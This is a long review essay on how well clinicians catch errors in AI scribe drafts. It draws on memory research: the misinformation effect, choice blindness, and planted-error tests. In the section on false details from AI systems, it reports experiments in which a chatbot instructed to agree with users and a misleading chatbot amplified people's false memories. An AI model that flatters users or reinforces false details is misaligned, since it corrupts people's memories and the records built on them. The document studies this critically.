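The mothers' catch rate was about 48% for changes of meaning and about 31% for wrong speakers. The second figure is surprisingly low, given that participants in the 2024 experiment were right about 96% of the speakers they named in free recall. The delays and conversations were different, but the contrast fits the point about choice, because people know who said the things they remember well, but a reviewer also has to check the rest.

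These catch rates might be too high or too low for doctors. The mothers waited three or four days, whereas a doctor may review the draft within minutes. But the mothers also worked from dialogue in its original order, which probably helps people remember more than a condensed note does. The researchers changed only central matters and deliberately left alone details such as the colour of a crayon or the number of stickers. A dose of 5 mg instead of 10 mg is more like the number of stickers than like an invented film, so it is reasonable to expect a lower catch rate for doses, but the researchers did not test changes to details of that kind.

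Half of the mothers knew from the start that they would have to remember the conversation, including its exact words, but they did no better than the others on any measure. Earlier studies of such warnings had mixed results, so it is unclear whether a doctor who expects to review a draft will remember more of the visit.

The mothers also objected to 27% of the passages that were exactly right. A reviewer can spoil correct text as well as repair errors. Suppose that one passage in ten is wrong and the reviewer corrects 48% of those, or 4.8 passages in every hundred. If she spoils more than 5.3% of the 90 correct passages, her review makes the record worse. A reviewer who doubted 27% of the correct passages would do so by wrongly changing a fifth of the ones she doubted. Doctors would probably raise fewer false alarms than the mothers, who knew that the researchers had tampered with the text,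 but a less suspicious reader would also catch fewer real errors.

Bruck and colleagues tested only review from memory. They didn't have a second group check the passages against the video, so their study doesn't measure how many changes a busy reader would find with the recording to hand.

### Why omissions should be harder to catch

Memory research gives some support to Kuhn's suspicion that omissions are harder to spot, because noticing one is closer to free recall than to recognition. If so, reviewers should catch omissions at a rate nearer to the quarter or third of a conversation that people recall unaided, and visible errors at a rate nearer to the mothers' 48%. This is an inference, since the participants in these experiments weren't checking AI accounts. It also assumes that reviewers search their memory for what a draft left out, and few doctors will spend as long on that as the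 students, who had ten minutes to write down a five-minute chat.

The mothers' results partly test this inference. Some of the altered passages left out several of the mother's questions, so the child seemed to have volunteered the answer. Mothers said something was wrong with 31% of the passages in this group, hardly more than the 27% for exact passages. This fits the inference, but the group also included passages with added prompts, and mothers were not clearly better at noticing swapped speakers, where nothing was missing. They may have remembered little about who asked what. A better test would delete a fact from some passages, alter a similar fact in others, and compare how often people notice each kind of error.

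A draft might also help a reviewer remember things it doesn't contain. In *The organization of memory for conversation*, Evans, Polyn and colleagues had pairs of people talk for 15 minutes and recall the conversation after 20 minutes, about four days and about ten days. After recalling one idea, people tended to recall the one that had followed it, especially within a topic. In the blood-pressure visit, the line about amlodipine might therefore remind the doctor that the patient mentioned dizziness a moment later. This help may be limited, because a clinical note sorts the conversation under headings, which separates remarks that came together. The tendency to recall the next idea was also weaker after four days than after 20 minutes.

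In the three-person experiment, one participant recalled about 26% of a conversation's ideas on average, and at least one of the two participants recalled 41%. This supports sending meeting notes to everyone who attended, because a second reviewer can recall ideas that the first has forgotten. But neither participant recalled the other 59%, so if the notes had omitted those ideas, nobody could have been expected to restore them without a cue.

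### Whether writing the notes helps people remember

Doctors who use a scribe still need their memory to check the draft, but they no longer write the note themselves, and writing it may have strengthened that memory. Weaker recall may mean weaker review. Mothers who recalled more details also corrected more of the passages whose meaning had been changed (r = 0.52), but the sample was only 24 people, and most of the other correlations between recall and recognition were close to zero.

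The most relevant experiment on writing down conversations is *MEMCONS* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2023), named after the memoranda officials write after important conversations. Somers reports the main figures in *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*. Twenty-one pairs of people talked, and one person in each pair then wrote down what had been said. These records contained 24% of the idea units and were 91% accurate. A week later, the writers recalled 18% of the conversation and their partners 13%, with equal accuracy. Both members of a pair recalled the same idea only 4.7% of the time.

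The writers recalled 46% of the ideas they had written down but only 9% of those they hadn't. Much of this gap would probably have existed without the writing, because people write down what they already remember well. Comparing the writers with the partners is fairer, and it gives a gain of five percentage points. The writers also wrote from memory after the conversation, which is good practice at remembering. A doctor who types while the patient talks gets less of that practice and has to divide her attention. The experiment had no group that read a ready-made record, so it can't show whether reviewing an AI draft refreshes memory as well as writing does.

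Other controlled experiments suggest that people remember less when they rely on a device or a piece of paper instead of their own memory. In *Snap & Write* (2025), participants watched five-minute lecture videos. They remembered more when they took notes, but less of the material they had photographed (20%) than of what they hadn't (23%). Photographing a slide is a little like using a scribe, since a device captures the content, but the person has to stop to take the picture, which may be what distracts them.

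Notes themselves can have the same effect. Eskritt and Ma (2014), in *Intentional forgetting*, used a card game in which players must remember where matching cards are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Taking Notes May Impede Your Ability to Remember Stuff*, players who wrote down the positions remembered less than players who only studied the cards, apparently because they expected to look at their notes. This result may be consistent with the 21-pair experiment, because the card players could copy what was in front of them, while the writers in that experiment had to retrieve the conversation from memory. A doctor who types the patient's words without thinking about them may gain no more than the card players did.

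### What doctors who use scribes report

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area in late 2024 and shadowed five of them at work. Five of the 17 interviewees said they remembered patients less well when they used a scribe. One physician could normally reread a note from the previous month and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but couldn't do so with the scribe's notes. The physician suspected that "it's actually the act of taking notes that solidifies things in my brain", but also wondered whether the scribe's notes were just badly laid out. If the layout is to blame, the memory may still be there and a better note could bring it back.

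Others described the difficulty at the time of review. One physician had to remember which points the scribe had left out and which to delete, and worried about forgetting them by the end of the day. Another didn't remember a statement and thought it was about "50/50" whether they had missed the patient saying it or the scribe had made it up. Without a recording to settle the question, the physician has to either keep a possible fabrication or delete something the patient may have said.

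Some doctors have stopped using AI scribes partly because they couldn't remember their consultations. In *AI scribes, memory, and the future of general practice*, Titford (2026) describes using one for most consultations over five months, then finding at follow-up visits that he could not remember the earlier ones. A GP writing as benngooch reports in *I Was an Enthusiastic Early Adopter of AI Scribes* that he reread a note after six weeks and couldn't remember the patient well enough to work out what was missing.

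These reports are plausible, but doctors also forget patients whose notes they wrote themselves, and a doctor who is already uneasy about a scribe may be more likely to notice the forgetting. Huang and colleagues didn't test anyone's memory. They asked about experiences in general, so the 5 out of 17 physicians who raised the problem can't be used to estimate how common it is.

A review by Seuren, Williams and Cresswell in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* adds little firm evidence. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes the review's concern that scribes could weaken recall, along with reports of clinicians who don't recognise their own notes. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) notes that these reports are anecdotal. Only 13 of the 27 articles in the review were empirical studies, and its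 analysis of risks relies mainly on editorials and opinion pieces.

### The case for freed attention

A doctor who isn't typing can listen more closely, and people remember more of what they attend to. Ten of the 17 physicians in the study by Huang and colleagues said that a scribe helped them listen and engage with patients, and two said they noticed more of patients' body language. A reviewer may especially need to remember body language, because an audio recording can't capture it. In the three-person experiment, the chess players recalled about half as much as the people being spoken to, which also suggests that attention helps memory. But the chess players were outside the conversation as well, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the game.

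Clinicians disagree about the balance. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026), one clinician said that thinking through a note "changes and solidifies your understanding of what's going on", while another felt more engaged and present without the documentation. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that writing is "probably more cognitively active than reading over a draft". He also said that typing used to remind him of questions he hadn't asked. One of the Toronto physicians likewise took a note that looked too short as a sign that something was missing from the visit.

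Both effects could be real. With a scribe, doctors would take in more of the conversation because they pay better attention, but forget it sooner because they don't write it down. A scribe might then help doctors who review the draft straight after the visit but hinder those who return to it weeks later. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning visits to a scribe or to the doctor's own notes and then, before showing the doctor the note, asking what the patient said. They would need to ask some doctors within minutes and others after several weeks, because most of the complaints about forgetting concern follow-up visits, when the audio may already be gone.

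## How reading a draft alters the memory used to check it

A reviewer has to read an account before checking it against memory, and reading it can change that memory. Suppose the doctor in the blood-pressure visit only vaguely remembers the dose. She reads "amlodipine 5 mg" in the draft and wonders whether that is right. Because she has just read it, 5 mg comes to mind easily and feels familiar, so she signs. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when people remember an event differently after reading or hearing something false about it.

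### The original experiment

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, used a design that most later studies have followed, in which people witness an event, receive a false detail about it, and then take a memory test. The study showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red car turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. One slide showed the car waiting at a stop sign for half of the students and at a yield sign for the rest. The students then answered 20 questions. One asked whether another car had passed the red one while it was stopped at the stop sign, or at the yield sign in the other version. About half of the students therefore read the name of the wrong sign in a question about something else.

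After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students saw both versions of the slide and picked the one they remembered. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong sign, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

In a further experiment with 648 students, the false detail misled them more when they saw it just before the test than when they saw it straight after the slides. A doctor who reviews a draft in the evening faces the same unfavourable timing, having had hours to forget the visit and judging each line seconds after reading it.

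The effect still appears with modern materials. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the timing experiment online, using a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and written statements from supposed fellow witnesses. People who read a statement that mentioned the wrong traffic sign were again less likely to report the right one.

### Why people report the false detail

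People sometimes remember a detail but not where it came from. The doctor remembers "5 mg", which could have come from the patient, the daughter or the draft. People who work with AI also make this mistake about their own work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people produced and developed ideas, with or without AI, and later often misremembered which parts had come from them and which from the AI.

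The text can also supply a detail that the reader never noticed or has forgotten. Some of the students probably never noticed the sign. When Loftus and colleagues tested people immediately, without mentioning any sign, up to 87% chose correctly. If everyone who hadn't noticed the sign guessed, and half guessed right, that 87% implies that about 26% hadn't noticed it. After two days, students who had read nothing about a sign did no better than chance, so by then little memory of it remained to contradict a false detail.

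Or people may remember correctly but trust the text more than themselves. Loftus and colleagues tested this with 90 students. After the test, they explained its purpose and asked the students which sign they had seen and which one the question had mentioned. This gave students who had merely gone along with the question a chance to say so, but only two of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong sign did. Wiechert and colleagues instead gave people four possible answers and had them bet points according to their confidence. The effect shrank but didn't disappear, which suggests that going along with the text explains part of it.

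Researchers still disagree about what happens to the original memory. The false detail might overwrite it or only block access to it. Wiechert and colleagues also tested the reverse order, giving people the misleading version before the original event, and found no effect. They think this favours overwriting or blocking over the idea that people report whichever version is more active in memory, but they warn that the order might explain the result.

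The record will be wrong whichever explanation is true, but the way to correct it differs. A doctor who deferred to the draft can still recall 10 mg if someone gives her a reason to doubt the text, while one who never registered the dose needs to check the recording or ask the patient.

### Altered versions of people's own statements

In the experiments closest to draft review, researchers show people a written version of what they reported earlier, but with some of the answers changed. Psychologists call failing to notice such a change "choice blindness" because researchers in the earliest studies secretly swapped things people had chosen, such as jams or photographs of faces.

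In *(Choice) Blind Justice*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018) describe two experiments they had published in 2016. In one, people watched slides of a theft and answered questions about details such as the colour of the thief's jacket. The researchers later showed them their answers, some of them altered, and then asked the same questions again. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes this design in more detail, with 165 students in the analysis. Each student answered ten questions on 15-point scales, and the researchers moved three of the answers by four points. For example, a student who had estimated the thief's height at five feet ten might be shown an answer of six feet.

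On the second test, the altered answers had moved an average of about one point, or a quarter of the way, towards the false version. Students changed 61% of the altered answers and 41% of the others. When they changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the false version 81.5% of the time. Only 4% of the students said afterwards that they had noticed anything like the manipulation, though up to 36% may have had some suspicion.

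In the second 2016 experiment, people saw slides of a man stealing a car stereo and picked his face out of six photographs. The researchers then showed some of them a different photograph, as if it were their choice, and asked how they had made it. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer*, almost half noticed the switch. When everyone saw the six photographs again, 54% of those who had missed the switch changed their choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed.

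In *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), 57% of the people who missed the switch and then changed their choice picked the false photograph, compared with about 20% expected if they had changed at random. Together, these figures mean that about one in six of the people shown a wrong photograph later identified the person in it as the thief.

The same paper by Stille and colleagues reports an experiment closer to checking a written account, because it measured both how often people corrected false answers and what they remembered after missing one. Fifty-four people watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and then marked how much they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses". While each participant worked on the second page, an experimenter changed three answers on the first by peeling off a sticker to expose fresh scales and filling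 in new marks. A second experimenter then read out the answers and asked the participant to explain them.

People accepted 39% of the 161 altered answers and corrected the rest. Almost three-quarters of the people accepted at least one, even though they had watched the film only minutes earlier and the alterations concerned central details, such as whether the kidnapper had held a knife to the woman. Few suspected that their answers had been changed. Three people said during the discussion that an answer wasn't theirs, and five more said so at the end. The others who made corrections usually blamed themselves for misreading the statement or marking the wrong end of the scale.

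The participants then answered a differently worded questionnaire about the film. When they had accepted an alteration, their new answer moved towards it 68% of the time. Answers that nobody had altered changed only 19% of the time. *Self-delivered misinformation* acknowledges that some people may have been trying to stay consistent with what they had just said, rather than remembering the film differently. The second questionnaire followed immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

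Some participants kept both their memory and the false answer by changing what the answer meant. One person, faced with a mark implying that the older man might have driven the car away, explained that the man had only jumped in and wasn't the driver. A doctor could do the same with the note "wrist splint applied" when she remembers only recommending a splint. She may decide that the note refers to the plan and leave the wording alone, and the next reader will take it literally.

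### A mistake that only a tape exposed

The same failure occurred outside the laboratory in an English criminal case. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) describe the case, that of Bernard Maughan, in *‘This Is the Person You Selected’*. A witness at a line-up said "I think it's number six", but the person running the line-up wrote down number seven, the suspect, and read the sentence back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor present objected, and the suspect was charged. Two years later, during the appeal, the defendant's solicitor reviewed the tapes and found the mistake.

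The witness had named number six only moments before, so ordinary forgetting is unlikely. Perhaps the witness wasn't listening closely, or noticed the mistake and didn't like to say so. The tape showed which number the witness had named, but not why the witness let the mistake pass. Without the tape, the defence would have had to rely on the memories of people who had already accepted the wrong number.

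Sagana and colleagues' experiments suggest that people sometimes notice a false record without objecting. In three small experiments, 57 people picked faces from line-ups and immediately saw their choices, a few of which the researchers had switched. About a third said nothing at the time, but nearly all of them reported noticing when asked afterwards. In the two experiments that included a second session 24 hours later, nobody had changed their choice to the false face.

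The results were worse after a delay. In another experiment, 52 people saw the switched photographs two days after making their choices and had to explain them as if to a judge. They failed to object to 68% of the switched photographs, and they still did not report noticing 39% when the researchers asked later. A two-day delay is realistic for a doctor who falls behind on her notes or an officer who finishes a report on the next shift.

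A witness's review of her own earlier statement may have helped convict a man in Oregon. Cochran and colleagues describe the case of Sheryl Hilde, who survived a shooting in 2003. In hospital, medicated and unable to speak, she failed to pick Samuel Lawson out of a line-up, but police led her through questions until she identified him as the gunman. A month later she again failed to pick him out. She had no memory of the hospital interview, but after reviewing her answers she came to believe them. At the trial she said she "always knew it was him". The court convicted Lawson in 2005, and the prosecution dropped the charges in 2014. Hilde's injuries and the police questioning could also have changed her memory, so we can't tell from this case how much reviewing her answers contributed.

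Patients who read their own notes may be influenced in the same way. In a study by Merckelbach and colleagues, which Cochran summarises, people rated how often they had psychological symptoms. The researchers raised two of the ratings by two points on a five-point scale and asked the participants to explain them. Sixty-three per cent accepted both, and a week later these people still rated the altered symptoms as more frequent than the others. A patient who reads an exaggerated symptom in an AI-written note might therefore repeat it at the next visit, and the repetition would look like independent confirmation.

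### False details from AI systems

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with AI in which 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned where the robbers had parked their car, although the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered on a form, and others typed their answers to a chatbot that asked the same fixed questions. The last group used a chatbot that also responded to each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree with people and reinforce what they said.

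| How people answered the misleading questions | False memories at once | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. The fixed chatbot did not do significantly more harm than the form, so the agreement probably made the difference, rather than the use of AI. An ambient scribe's draft is more like the form because it doesn't respond to the reader. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether her recollection is right, and finds that it readily agrees, is closer to the last group.

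The gap between the agreeable-chatbot group and the group without misleading questions narrowed over the week, from 26 to 16 percentage points. The chatbot group's figure hardly changed, while the other group's almost doubled. One possible reason is that the first memory test had to mention the false details to ask about them.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) included a condition that looks much more like reading a draft. After reading a news-style article, 180 people either read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. They then judged which of 15 points had appeared in the article. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot wrongly accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones.

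The misleading summary had a weaker effect. According to the paper's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was small and could have been chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested memory for an article rather than for something people had lived through. Still, this is the most direct evidence on how reading a false AI summary affects memory, and it suggests less harm than the chatbot results do.

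In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied people who wrote an account with AI instead of checking a finished one. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second video of an apparent robbery, waited 15 minutes and wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Some used the ordinary chatbot and others used a version that asked open questions taken from a guide to interviewing witnesses. An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test. Every participant used AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI helped or harmed their memory.

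The two groups did differ in how well people judged their own understanding. With the ordinary chatbot, people who felt they had understood the event clearly also rated the chatbot's output as more accurate (r = 0.66). With the version that asked questions, people who felt this way remembered more of the event (r = 0.55). If the first result held more widely, the reviewers who felt surest of their memory would also trust the draft most, whether or not their memory was good. But the groups had 13 and 15 members, and the researchers examined several possible relationships, so either result could be due to chance.

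### How far the experiments apply to real reviewers

Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers watching a stranger's misfortune on a screen, whereas a doctor has a professional reason to remember the dose and knows which doses make sense. A personal stake does seem to protect memory. Cochran and colleagues report that when researchers altered people's answers about their own past misconduct, such as shoplifting, they missed only about 15% of the changes. In a version with a week's delay, they missed 36%, so the delay may have cancelled much of the benefit.

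The researchers also planted the errors themselves, at a high rate. Cochran altered three answers in ten, whereas most AI notes in the strict audit by Fox and colleagues had no confirmed error. Frequent errors can make people more alert. In the two-day experiment, participants objected to 23% of the first switched photographs and 40% of the second. Stille and colleagues found no such increase. If the effect is real, reviewers who seldom meet errors may notice a smaller share of them than the laboratory participants did.

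People reviewing a draft are supposed to look for mistakes. Except in studies of warnings, none of the participants were told to do this before they read the false material. The mothers in the study by Bruck and colleagues were told to, but they corrected only about half of the passages whose meaning the researchers had changed.

Doctors also know that software wrote the draft, whereas people in the altered-statement experiments thought they were reading their own words. Knowing that someone else wrote the words doesn't necessarily protect a reader's memory. Cochran told half of his students that the answers were another participant's, and by one of his two measures their memories changed more, perhaps because they had no reason to compare the answers with what they had said earlier. Trust in the source seems to matter more. In an older study that Stille and colleagues describe, a false account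 of a car accident had less influence when it seemed to come from the guilty driver or his lawyer than when it seemed to come from a neutral bystander. Doctors who have found a scribe accurate for weeks will see it as more like the bystander.

All of these experiments added or changed details, so they provide little evidence about omissions, which are probably the most common errors in AI notes. They don't show, for example, whether reading a note that leaves out the patient's dizziness makes the doctor less likely to remember it.

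None of the experiments let people replay the event while they checked the text, so they can't show how much better source-backed review would be. They do point to one advantage of a recording, which is that reading a false account doesn't change it. But a doctor usually opens the recording when a line looks doubtful, and one whose memory has shifted towards the draft won't have that doubt.

This shift in memory can also mislead anyone who later investigates a dispute. In Axon's default statement, officers affirm that the report matches their recollection, but they sign the statement after reading the draft. If an officer then testifies to the same details from memory, the agreement between report and testimony is weak evidence that either is correct.

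### Warnings, recalling first, and noticing errors

People who notice a false detail are much less likely to adopt it, a pattern that memory researchers call the discrepancy detection principle. The 54% and 13% in the line-up experiment fit this pattern, but noticing may not fully explain the difference. People who remember the thief's face well are more likely to spot the wrong photograph and also more likely to stay with their original choice. In the two-day experiment by Sagana and colleagues, the people who objected to the first switched photograph had originally identified every relevant face correctly, while the others had been right 84% of the time.

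Large changes are easier to notice than small ones. In the kidnapping experiment, the alterations that people corrected had moved their marks by an average of 60 mm on a 96 mm scale, compared with 49 mm for the ones they accepted. Even people who correct a false answer may still be influenced by it. When people re-marked an altered answer, 64% of the new marks were on the altered side of the original mark, and only 17% matched the original exactly. The new marks differed from the originals by only about 8 mm on average, though, and if the original marks were near the end of the scale, there was little room to miss in the other direction.

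A general warning before reading doesn't seem to make people more likely to notice errors. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, some participants learned that "procedural errors can occur" before they saw a switched photograph. The warnings helped people detect the switch sooner but did not raise the share who detected it. A line at the top of a draft saying that AI can make mistakes is a similar warning.

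Warnings do better at limiting the false details people later report. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes a large literature, including a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, in which warnings reduced the misinformation effect even when they came after the false detail. The most effective warnings explain exactly what the researchers did. The paper's own experiment is relevant to doctors because it tested memory for one of several similar events, much like one blood-pressure visit among many. Participants who were told that other people's reports might contain errors and that they should rely on their own memory endorsed fewer false details on a recognition test. This suggests that the original memory often survives and that people can get back to it. However, a warning can do harm if it also makes a reviewer distrust correct lines, as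 the mothers who expected errors sometimes did.

Evidence conflicts on whether recalling the event before reading the draft protects a reviewer's memory. Stille and colleagues cite several studies in which an early memory test protected people against later misinformation, and several others in which it made them more susceptible. The harm appeared only when the early test asked the same specific questions as the final one. Their own participants had answered questions about the film before seeing any false answers, but the false answers still had a large effect.

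Writing the recollection down before reading the draft could help even if recalling it doesn't strengthen the memory. The researchers in these experiments could detect changes in people's answers only because they had kept the first set. A doctor who notes "amlodipine 10, dizzy twice, chest not examined" before opening the draft likewise has a short record that the draft can't have influenced. She can then compare the draft with her note instead of with a memory that the draft may already have changed. The note would also help her catch an omission, such as the dizziness, if she remembered it when writing the note. None of these experiments tested this with AI drafts, and writing the note would take some of the time that the scribe is meant to save.

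## What reviewers catch and what they sign

In Great Britain, software that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device. Fox and colleagues point out that this classification rests on the clinician's review. Their audit covered only unreviewed drafts, but other researchers have studied what clinicians notice and change in drafts of their own visits. A few have planted errors in texts and counted how many readers removed, and only these experiments measure a catch rate.

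### What physicians noticed in their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use an ambient scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 draft notes from their own visits, but most rated fewer, so the ratings cover 356 notes, or 4.7% of the total.

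Physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the draft misused information from the visit, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. One draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor hadn't planned, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

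The raters seem to have worked from memory. Taylor and colleagues mention no transcript or recording in the rating procedure, list recall bias as a limitation, and recommend that later studies compare drafts with transcripts. Half of the ratings came within 3.9 hours of the visit, but a quarter came more than 21 hours after it.

A physician who has forgotten a symptom can't report that the draft lacks it. The 18% is therefore the share of drafts in which a physician noticed an omission, and the share that contained one is higher if the physicians missed any. If they noticed half, and no draft had more than one, the true figure would be 36%. Likewise, the finding that 94.7% of drafts had no serious error means only that the physicians noticed none in those drafts. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes another deployment in which clinicians audited their own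 notes to judge safety.

In their audit, Fox and colleagues compared notes with transcripts, so forgetting couldn't lower their count, yet they found omissions in only 15.4% of notes. Both counts are probably too low, for different reasons. The audit's strict panel threw out most suspected omissions as unimportant or arguable. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians a broader question, whether the draft left out anything they would have included. Of the 64 omissions the physicians reported, 28 had the lowest severity rating, and a strict panel might have rejected many of those. Forgetting lowered the physicians' count while the broad question raised it, and the result happened to be close to the audit's.

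The audit's lenient standard is closer to the question the physicians answered. Under it, the reviewing model confirmed about 2.5 omissions per note, though some were duplicates. The physicians reported an omission in fewer than one draft in five. They may have missed most of the omissions, or they may have counted fewer of them as important than the model did. The products also differed, and most of the audited consultations involved actors or invented patients. Fox and colleagues call the match "consistency rather than a validation of either".

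### Why editing doesn't measure catching

The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 14.9% of the drafts untouched. If the rated drafts were typical, 68% of all drafts gave their physicians no concern, so attentive reviewers could have signed far more than 14.9% unchanged. Physicians would then have edited at least 53% of all drafts (68% minus 14.9%) without having found an error in them. Some doctors may have stopped looking hard, but these figures don't show it, contrary to Bala's (2026) reading of them in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*

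*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and found 1,804 changes. Most of the edited passages concerned medical content, with 40.0% involving tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications. Some edits looked like corrections, such as changing "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. Others added detail ("cramping" became "cramping at night"), expressed doubt ("due to" became "likely due to") or used a medical term ("pain" became "myalgia"). Guo and colleagues didn't compare the notes with recordings, so they couldn't tell how many edits fixed an error, how many errors remained, or whether an edit had introduced a new one.

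Clinicians also edit for reasons other than accuracy. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians. Of these, 17 talked about correcting errors, but more talked about adding specialist detail (25), meeting billing or legal requirements (25), and making the note shorter or more professional (26). One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Oncologists added details of consent discussions that billing rules require but that doctors don't naturally say to patients. Such edits can be proper and still move the note further from what people said during the visit.

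A serious correction can be small. Changing 5 mg to 10 mg in a 300-word note alters about 0.3% of the words. A doctor could rewrite a third of the note in her own style, changing a hundred times as many words, and still miss the wrong dose.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how much physicians edit over time, since a physician who stops editing may have stopped reading. That could be a useful warning sign, but editing would also fall if the scribe improved or learned the physician's preferences. A hospital would have to check some signed notes against a source to know which had happened.

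### Tests with planted errors

Researchers don't know how many errors a real draft contains. Fox and colleagues describe a scribe vendor's study (Bergman and colleagues) in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the faulty notes or the software raised many false alarms. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

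Biro and colleagues, who also ran the test of two scribes with scripted visits, did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary-care physicians from 13 clinics read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four faulty drafts:

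- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One suggested a stomach bug when a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each of the four errors, so 25% to 35% fixed any given one. Only one physician fixed all four.

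For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed the error, at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. This is more direct evidence than any of the deployment data that reviewers can edit a draft without catching its errors.

Forgetting can't explain these misses, because the physicians had the patient's message to read. They were in effect doing source-backed review, and the source was only a few lines long. The mothers in the study by Bruck and colleagues did better, correcting 48% of the changed meanings from memory after several days, but they knew that researchers had altered the passages. The physicians' task was also different, since they had to judge whether advice was medically sound, whereas someone reviewing a visit note has to judge whether something happened. A physician who hadn't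 kept up with vaccination guidance could have read that draft carefully and seen nothing wrong.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. This seems to count against the idea that omissions are harder to catch, but the physicians could read the worrying symptoms in the patient's message and see that the reply didn't deal with them. A doctor checking a visit note from memory has no such list. With only four errors and 20 readers, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. It leaves open whether reviewers working from memory catch fewer omissions than visible errors.

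Other tests gave readers different materials. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI summaries beside the source documents and highlighted important sentences the summaries had left out. Fox and colleagues estimate that the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, and regard this as an optimistic upper bound. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who had 12 radiologists look for missing words that were detectable from the text alone.

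| Readers | What they could check against | Errors they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers (Bruck and colleagues) | Memory, three or four days old | 48% of changed meanings |
| 20 physicians (Biro and colleagues) | The patient's message | 25–35% |
| Three clinicians (*CARE*) | The source document | 50.4% of omissions |
| 12 radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | The text itself | 42–92% of missing words, 61.8% on average |

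The tasks in these rows differ too much to show how much a source helps reviewers. The rows do suggest that a careful professional with everything needed to check a draft can still miss half or more of its errors. Biro and colleagues' simulation may also differ from ordinary inbox work, where staff may leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported that overall use of AI-drafted replies at a large New York health system was only 19.4%. Staff there could ignore a draft and write a short reply themselves, whereas a doctor who ignores a scribe's draft has to write the whole note.

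### Automation bias and lack of time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. People may follow wrong output despite having information that contradicts it, or they may fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. In the blood-pressure visit, an example of the first would be a doctor signing "5 mg" after hearing the daughter say 10. An example of the second would be the doctor not adding the dizziness because it wasn't in the draft.

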